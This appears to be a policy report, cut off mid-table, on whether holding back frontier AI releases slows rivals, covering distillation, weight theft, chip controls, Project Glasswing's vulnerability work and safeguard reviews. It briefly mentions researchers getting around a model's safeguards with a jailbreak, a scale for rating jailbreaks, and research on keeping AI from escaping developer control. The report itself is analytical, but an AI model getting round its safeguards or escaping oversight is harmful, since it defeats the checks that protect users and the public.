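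According to Fudan University, a White House memorandum of April 2026 called for companies and the government to share information about distillation. Michael Kratsios, who wrote it, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies became better at detecting distillation. If he is right, the lag should grow once American companies block more of it.

### Open and stolen weights

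Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Other developers can then train the model further and sell the result without paying for the original training. They need only enough chips to adapt and run the model.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models in November 2023, when it was eight months old. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that some of its technology came from Meta's open Llama model, although its founder said the company had trained its system from scratch with its own data. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's model. This dependence later weakened, and within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had open models of their own among the world's best, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

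Developers that download a model don't necessarily learn how to build the next one. They get the parameters, but often not the training data or the record of failed experiments. A company that only adapts other developers' models therefore has to wait for them to publish the next one.

Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model gains its capabilities. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief needs a way into the developer's systems, time to copy very large files unnoticed, and enough chips to run the model. Strong security and limits on how much data can leave a building make theft harder.

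A model's weights can still be stolen during a hold, because they already exist. The hold may even make theft more attractive, since nobody can buy the same capability legally. Staged release adds to the risk if the developer gives out the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted it on a public forum. Partners that use a model on the developer's computers don't receive a copy they could leak.

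### Do chip controls slow the spread?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls make independent discovery slower and more expensive, and they limit how many copies of a finished model Chinese companies can run. Developers there can still read papers and collect answers from other companies' models, but they need chips to use either.

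The cost model gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of computing could slow Chinese developers. If they had a tenth of the leaders' computing for each model and algorithms improved threefold a year, they would be 2.1 years behind. The measured lag of four to nine months corresponds to the leaders having only 1.4 to 2.3 times as much computing. Either Chinese developers have had more than a tenth of the leaders' computing for their best models, or they have made up for the shortage in other ways, including distillation.

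There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to large-scale computing and capital was one reason for China's focus on efficient models and practical uses. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing for the same reason. DeepSeek also delayed a model in 2025 after it had trouble training on Huawei's chips.

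Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres that use Nvidia chips. American policy has changed repeatedly. Washington barred exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but by July Nvidia said the government had approved sales under licence. Washington announced tighter limits again in November 2026. Tobin reports that China has put nearly $100 billion since 2014 into a fund for its own semiconductor industry, which could eventually make foreign controls less important.

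Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, and they have since caught up faster while the controls were in force. The controls therefore do not keep China far behind, but they may still slow it down, because the lag might have shrunk further without them. A delay of some months seems more plausible than no effect or a delay of years.

Chip controls add to the benefit of a hold only if the hold is longer than the followers' lag would be without them. Suppose the only follower is four months behind and chip controls add another month. A six-month hold then protects for five months instead of four, but a 19-day hold protects for 19 days either way.

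### Which routes need a public release?

| Route | What it needs | What slows it | Open during a hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Chips, data, skilled staff | Cost, chip controls | Yes |
| Cheaper training | Better algorithms and chips | Secrecy, slow research | Yes |
| Published papers | A developer willing to publish | Secrecy | Yes, for methods already published |
| Staff who change employer | Job offers | Trade-secret law, loyalty, pay | Yes |
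| Proof of possibility | An announcement or a credible leak | Silence | Yes, unless the model is secret |
| Theft of weights | Access to the developer's systems | Security | Yes |
| Distillation | Access to the model's answers | Blocked accounts, limits on use | Mostly closed |
| Open weights | Publication of the weights | The developer's refusal to publish | Closed |

A hold prevents most distillation of a new model but not all, because a staged release still gives some outsiders access. The 20 or so organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview were few enough for OpenAI to monitor closely, but a larger group would be harder to monitor. Followers can also keep distilling the leader's older models, so a hold protects only what is new in the latest one.

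The leading American developers rarely publish the weights of their best models, so a hold on one of these models mainly blocks distillation. The effect on followers depends mostly on how much they rely on distillation. But if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a hold keeps everyone else from getting the complete model.

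## Does holding back a release slow the followers too?

Briefly holding back one finished model probably does little to slow competitors who are trying to catch up. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from ordinary customers, but OpenAI came close to its hacking ability 16 days after Anthropic announced it. Followers probably lose more time when they depend on answers from the leader's model or don't know that a capability exists. Past cases can't give a precise figure for the time lost, because nobody can observe when a follower would have finished if the leader had released its model immediately.

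### Pass-through from 0 to 1

Pass-through is the share of the leader's delay that also delays a follower:

pass-through (p) = days the follower loses ÷ days the leader's release is late

If pass-through is complete (p = 1), the follower depends wholly on the release and is delayed as long as the leader, as would happen to a company that only adapts other developers' published weights. If there is no pass-through (p = 0), the follower arrives when it would have anyway, perhaps because its own model was already in training. Pass-through can be negative if the hold encourages the follower to hurry.

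Even a small pass-through (p) can make a hold delay a capability by the hold's full length. Suppose a hold lasts 180 days and the only follower is 120 days behind. If p is 0, the public gets the capability 120 days late. If p is 0.25, the follower is delayed by 45 days and the capability is 165 days late. If p is 1/3 or more, the follower arrives no earlier than the leader's own release, so the delay is the full 180 days. If the follower speeds up instead and p is −0.25, the delay shrinks to 75 days.

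The value of p depends on what the leader withholds. Of the ways capabilities spread, only distillation and open weights clearly require access to the model. An announcement is enough to show rivals that a capability is possible.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1

In each of these cases, the developer announced a model before ordinary users could have all of it.

| Model | Announced | First access | General release | First comparable rivals |
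|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Smaller versions for everyone; full version for research partners from May | 5 November 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Approved applicants from June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | Gopher, December 2020 (unpublished); Jurassic-1, August 2021 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Preview version for paying customers, same day | 5 December 2024 (full version, paying customers) | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 |
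| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected security partners | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 with safeguards | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026; GLM-5.3 (open weights), August 2026 |

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 gave outsiders enough detail to copy the version the company was holding back. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used that description to train a model of the same size with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and put it online. The hold lasted 264 days, but the public had a comparable model after 189. Gokaslan and Cohen didn't need the weights OpenAI was withholding, so the pass-through of the delay to them was probably close to 0. The hold may even have encouraged them, since there is little reason to copy a model that anyone can download.

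With GPT-3, the cost of computing seems to have held followers back more than the limits on access to the model did. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) examined nine similar models and found that access to computing power was a significant barrier, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 sped up the followers. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the study, the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, came seven months after GPT-3's publication, and the first equally good model with open weights, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months.

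DeepMind trained Gopher without GPT-3's weights, which OpenAI has never published, and then kept Gopher secret for a year. This secrecy may have slowed other developers more than OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 did, because they couldn't read about the method or know that it had worked. By the time OpenAI dropped the waiting list, the Israeli company AI21 Labs had been offering Jurassic-1, a model about the size of GPT-3, to the public for three months.

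OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning but did not hold back the model itself, since paying customers could use a preview on the day of the announcement. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later and released R1 after 130 days, so hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI's method for a few months at most. If OpenAI had kept o1 entirely secret for longer, R1 might also have come later. If it had announced o1 but withheld access, DeepSeek could not have learned from the model's answers but would still have known what to aim for.

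### When did others match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. That day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for limited release. If OpenAI was that close to finishing, Anthropic's hold could hardly have delayed it much.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. According to The Decoder, AISI found that it roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in simulated attacks, although Mythos did better in the 32-step attack on a company network, reaching about step 22 on average. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system.

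Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. A model far ahead of the trend can still have a close rival, because another company may make the same jump at almost the same time.

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both reached ordinary customers with safeguards against misuse. For a government worried about criminals, the date a comparable open-weight model appeared matters more, because users can remove its safeguards.

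In June, security researchers found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). The security-testing company XBOW, quoted by Aspen Digital, said the model was not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, UK AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% in July.

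Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that, by the company's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78%.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic on 29 September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In their tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger of a rival's open model, but the result also made its own restricted model look less exceptional.

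Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag on an index that combines many hacking tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. Depending on the test, an open-weight model therefore took about four and a half months to match Mythos, or longer.

Open models have caught up most clearly at finding flaws. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications it had built for the test, so none of the models could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and both did at least as well as every model from Google, xAI and OpenAI in the test. The test didn't include any Claude model.

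### Why these dates don't settle the matter

The time a follower takes combines its ordinary lag with any extra delay caused by the hold. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after the announcement, or about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's hold lasted 63 days, if it ended with the release of Fable 5. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, then:

143 = L + 63p

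Here L is the lag there would have been without the hold. L is 143 days if the pass-through p is 0, about 112 days if p is 0.5, and 80 days if p is 1. All three are plausible lags for a Chinese developer, so the dates are consistent with any pass-through from 0 to 1.

Comparing many models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers tend to hold back the models they consider unusually capable, and such models would probably take longer to match even without a hold. If followers took six months to match held-back models and four months to match others, the holds might have caused none of the difference.

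It might be better to compare skills that the leader withholds with skills that it sells. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models on general tests but did much worse at writing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation. American agencies allege that Moonshot learned from Fable 5's answers. If so, it would have got few examples of hacking, because Fable 5's safeguards limit those. Withholding this one skill would then have slowed Moonshot.

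But hacking may be harder to learn, or Moonshot may have worked on it less. GLM-5.3's much better results a month later also suggest that a Chinese developer could acquire the skill without general access to Mythos.

### How developers respond to a delay

Since a hold doesn't restrict internal use, the leader can keep improving the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A follower whose programmers use the leader's public models has to work with older tools for longer, so the leader's private lead may grow even if the hold doesn't delay the follower's next release.

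Some companies might keep their best models private even without a rule. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a narrow lead could earn more by using its best model to build products than by selling access to competitors. Sam Altman rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Keeping models private would also cost developers much of the revenue they earn from selling access. But they would give up less during a long regulatory hold that allowed internal use, because they couldn't sell access to the new model anyway.

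A pause in training has the opposite effect on the leader's research. If p is the share of the pause that also slows rivals, then:

lead after the pause = lead before − (1 − p) × length of the pause

A developer that is 120 days ahead and pauses for 42 days keeps a lead of 78 days if its rivals continue at the same pace. If the pause also delays its rivals by half as long, 21 days, it keeps a lead of 99 days. A developer only a few weeks ahead could lose first place.

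Amodei applies the same logic to countries. In a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses, he argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as long as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This assumes that p is 0. More generally, the longest pause that keeps first place is the lead divided by 1 − p. With a six-month lead, that is six months if China doesn't slow down at all, and a year if China is delayed by half the length of the pause.

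Rivals may follow a leader's example. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Anthropic's example was the only reason, those 14 days alone would be a pass-through of 0.22 from the 63-day hold. But Z.ai may have had other reasons. Its restriction was also temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

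Statements of support are weaker evidence that other developers would slow down too. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, noted that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements committed them to nothing.

A delay can also make rivals try harder. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and colleagues studied companies competing for a single patent. A company that sees no way to get ahead may give up, but one that could overtake the leader keeps spending. A follower could therefore speed up if a pause brings it within reach of first place. The effect should be weaker in AI than in a patent race, because a developer in second place can still sell its model.

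### A model of two countries in a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when self-interest would lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. The preprint comes from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

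One state, the Frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the Laggard. Each chooses once, either to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which harms both states equally. A state that pauses avoids causing this risk but is less likely to win. Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
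- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- The uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence is σ. When it is high, a lead is less likely to decide the race.

If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ ÷ σ))

Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^(0.15 ÷ σ). With σ at 0.1, one of two level states can raise its chance from 50% to 82% by racing while the other pauses. The possible outcomes are:

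- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause, because losing control would cost too much.
- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each prefers to pause if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. Both pausing and both racing are stable.
- **Subversion:** The Frontrunner pauses while the Laggard races to overtake it.

The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome, calculated from the preprint's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

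| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When states are evenly matched, a joint pause becomes possible once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and it becomes the only stable outcome once losing control is 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps some of the benefit (W = 0.7), these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Sinha therefore sees a problem in statements such as President Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins", which imply that the loser keeps nothing (W = 1) and leave the least room for agreement.

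Sinha reads Amodei's September essay as a case of Subversion, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while chip controls hold China back. Sinha argues that the Laggard stops racing when its fear of catastrophe grows, and that a smaller supply of chips doesn't have this effect. The formulas support this argument, since widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the cost at which the Laggard would pause from 3.6 to 4.1.

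But if the Laggard races while the Frontrunner pauses, the wider gap also cuts the Laggard's chance of winning from 38% to 8% and the risk of catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%. In this model, chip controls could therefore reduce the danger without persuading China to stop.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on their own judgement of several surveys, although Sinha describes it as a survey median. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a very bad outcome. The model leaves out third countries, repeated decisions and the option of slowing down without stopping. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause.

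They conclude that competition still dominates, though a stable pause may be closer than people assume. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether the necessary conditions exist today. The model applies only loosely to delayed releases, because a state can keep developing AI while it holds back a finished product.

### One company, one country or every country

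When a hold covers more developers, fewer rivals can end it early. Suppose a hold lasts 240 days, the nearest American rival is 30 days behind and the nearest Chinese rival is 150 days behind. The table shows how late the capability reaches the public, depending on how much of the delay passes through to developers the rule doesn't cover.

| Developers under the hold | Delay with p = 0 | Delay with p = 0.2 |
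|---|---|---|
| One American company | 30 days | 78 days |
| All American companies | 150 days | 198 days |
| All companies in every country | 240 days | 240 days |

The June order against Anthropic held back one company. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, and argues that open-weight models become more attractive when the United States tightens restrictions. GLM-5.2 wasn't as good as Fable 5, but the hold couldn't have delayed it, because Z.ai must have prepared it before the order.

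American companies could also agree among themselves to delay releases, but competition law may prohibit such agreements, and Amodei has asked for an exemption. An agreement wouldn't bind foreign developers.

The American Enterprise Institute argued in 2025 that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, it pointed out that shortly after public figures called for a ban, Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Amodei fears that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He also expects Chinese projects to take safety risks that American companies avoid.

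Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI models means as much as Amodei assumes. Drones, for example, also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers. He would look for specific differences in capability, such as an ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems can't detect. He also warns that a very large American lead could provoke China to act, for example against Taiwan, before the advantage became permanent.

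These arguments mostly concern a halt in development, and a hold on releases would help China much less. Suppose every American model comes out 60 days late and Chinese developers keep to their schedule. A Chinese developer that is 150 days behind would then appear to be 90 days behind. Even under a permanent rule, this shift would happen only once, because each new model is late by the same 60 days. Repeated training pauses, by contrast, would reduce the American lead each time. A hold on releases would not change the American companies' internal lead, although Chinese companies could win customers who don't want to wait.

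If every capable country joined the hold, no developer could end it early by releasing an equivalent model. Amodei proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Sinha likens the problem of checking compliance to the one behind the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance.

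A pause in training would be hard to verify because, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running a model for customers. Foreign governments can easily see a public release, so a worldwide hold on releases would be easier to check. But governments and companies could still use the unreleased models in secret.

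## What is done with the time a delay provides?

So far, developers and their partners have mostly used delays to find software flaws and strengthen safeguards. Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had turned up almost 38,000 suspected flaws by November 2026, and the company knew of patches for 629. The government reviews of June and July led to at least one better filter against misuse, but officials have published no results. A hold of 30 or 90 days is long enough to improve a filter or issue an urgent patch, but not to replace the world's encryption, which takes years.

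### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nobody can keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

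She would instead treat the interval before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. In that time, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Much of this work doesn't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had urged more work on adaptation to complement efforts to change what the models can do.

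Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying wide availability and by forecasting capabilities earlier. Suppose tests in January show that a dangerous capability is coming, the first model with it appears in April, and anyone can download an equivalent in August. Defenders who act on the forecast in January have seven months to prepare, three more than if they had waited until April, without any release being delayed.

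Toner thinks adaptation may not be enough. The buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already available much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but no experience of dealing with machines more capable than people.

### Project Glasswing

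Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, was an attempt to use the time a delay provides. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) named launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations initially had access to Mythos Preview, and in June the company added roughly 150 more from over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the added organisations work in power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain software that other organisations rely on.

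The partners quickly found serious flaws, more than 10,000 of them by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can reuse and volunteers often maintain. The table's May counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. The September counts come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November counts come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

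| 2026 | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview before most of this work was done. By the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had patched roughly 400 of the open-source flaws. Thousands of others were still unpatched, and someone with a similar model could find them. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, so it is unclear how many users had installed the fixes.

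These figures exclude repairs the partners made to their own products, for which there is no published total. Those repairs were probably faster, because a company can assign staff to fix its own code, while a volunteer maintainer may have little time. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

### Are the results as good as Anthropic says?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited the project several times. His November audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months, which may be partly because it includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier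 had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims.

Many of the flaws also appear to be less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 reports that they published. They decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that the other six were low severity.

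Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many findings lead to useful repairs.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and he doubts that the danger was as great as the company suggested. But flaws usually enter the public catalogue around the time a fix is available, so the low number provides little evidence about the thousands that remain unpatched. It could also be low because the early repairs worked.

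### Why repairs are slow

Someone usually has to reproduce an open-source flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report before anyone can repair it. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

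In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Future patches will probably take longer, because that average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Between 22 May and 2 November, known patches rose by 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are wrong or duplicate others, but new reports are arriving faster than patches.

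Anthropic has since tried to relieve the bottleneck. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. It also began offering Mythos 5 through security products that give users a suggested patch or an alert but no direct access to the model. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and assess the results themselves, which removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers but gives maintainers more work.

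Companies can patch some software flaws without a held-back model such as Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the product's launch. Early access to Mythos mattered most for finding subtle flaws that older models miss.

Once a patch exists, users still have to install it. The software industry usually publishes details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch is available, or after 90 days if nobody has produced one, but many organisations take longer than 45 days to install a patch. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. An attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, so a patch adds to the danger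 until users install it.

### What the holds did for safeguards

Holding back Mythos Preview gave Anthropic time to build filters as well as look for flaws. On 2 June, the company wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model and knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 a week later. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The extra staff may have contributed as much as the extra time.

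The government's June review of Fable 5 dealt with a much narrower problem, the technique Amazon's researchers had used to get around those safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The main known change is a new classifier, a small AI system that looks for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

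This may not have removed much danger, if weaker models could indeed do the same. Anthropic also reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. For Mythos 5, Gold reports only that the company and officials addressed "undisclosed risks", so outsiders can't judge what that review achieved.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which may be a more lasting result. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. If the scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic and the government could at least have based their arguments on the same criteria.

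OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. At general release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the top model's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards did. It is hard to tell how much the 13-day preview contributed. OpenAI had already announced its largest automated test, more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, on the day the preview began, and it gave the same figure at general release.

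Later reviews are no easier to assess. The administration's testing framework is confidential, and neither officials nor companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra "productive" but gave no findings. Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train a model to pass published tests, but the government could still report how many models it had reviewed and how many faults developers had fixed as a result.

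### Are six weeks enough for safety research?

Amodei makes a much larger claim for the value of time spent on preventing AI from escaping its developers' control. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study, and he likened studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are far more informative, and in his September essay he argued that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", provided developers used it to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

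Anthropic's own delay to its next model is much shorter, at six weeks or more. The company says it has moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Both are useful, but a count of fixes doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Critics have objected that Anthropic published no criteria for ending the delay. When training starts, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company had finished the work or simply reached the planned date.

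In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also worries that the tests and audits in Amodei's proposed law would have no force unless a bad result had consequences.

Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain a year, the shorter of the two periods Amodei mentions. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait before each new model helps build the next would gain only about four months in total. A short delay can still be worthwhile for a task with a clear end, such as closing known security holes, but alignment research has no such end, and nobody knows whether a year would be enough.

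### Replacing encryption

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. Governments therefore want organisations to switch to newer methods. The most important of these are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to replace, to replace the most important systems by 2031 and to finish by 2035.

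The switch is slow because encryption is built into so many products, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. A company that controls both a browser and the servers it connects to can switch with a software update. Equipment in factories and power stations may stay in use for decades, and some of it can't be updated.

AI has made the schedule less certain. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model, including a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break the main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue switching. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

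Other discoveries, still unpublished, concern encryption already in use. Because of them, US officials urged a faster switch that week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

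A 90-day hold would cover about 3% of the time left until 2035. It wouldn't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt once it has the means. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Restricting access could still give the makers of the most exposed products a few months to fix them before attackers learn of a weakness.

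### What fits inside 30 or 90 days?

If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and users then get the customary 45 days to install it, the repair takes 59 days. Defenders would have to report the flaw by day 31 of a 90-day hold to finish in time. In a 30-day hold, users would have only about 16 days to install the patch, even if the flaw were reported on the first day.

| Preparation | Approximate time | Within 30 days? | Within 90 days? |
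|---|---|---|---|
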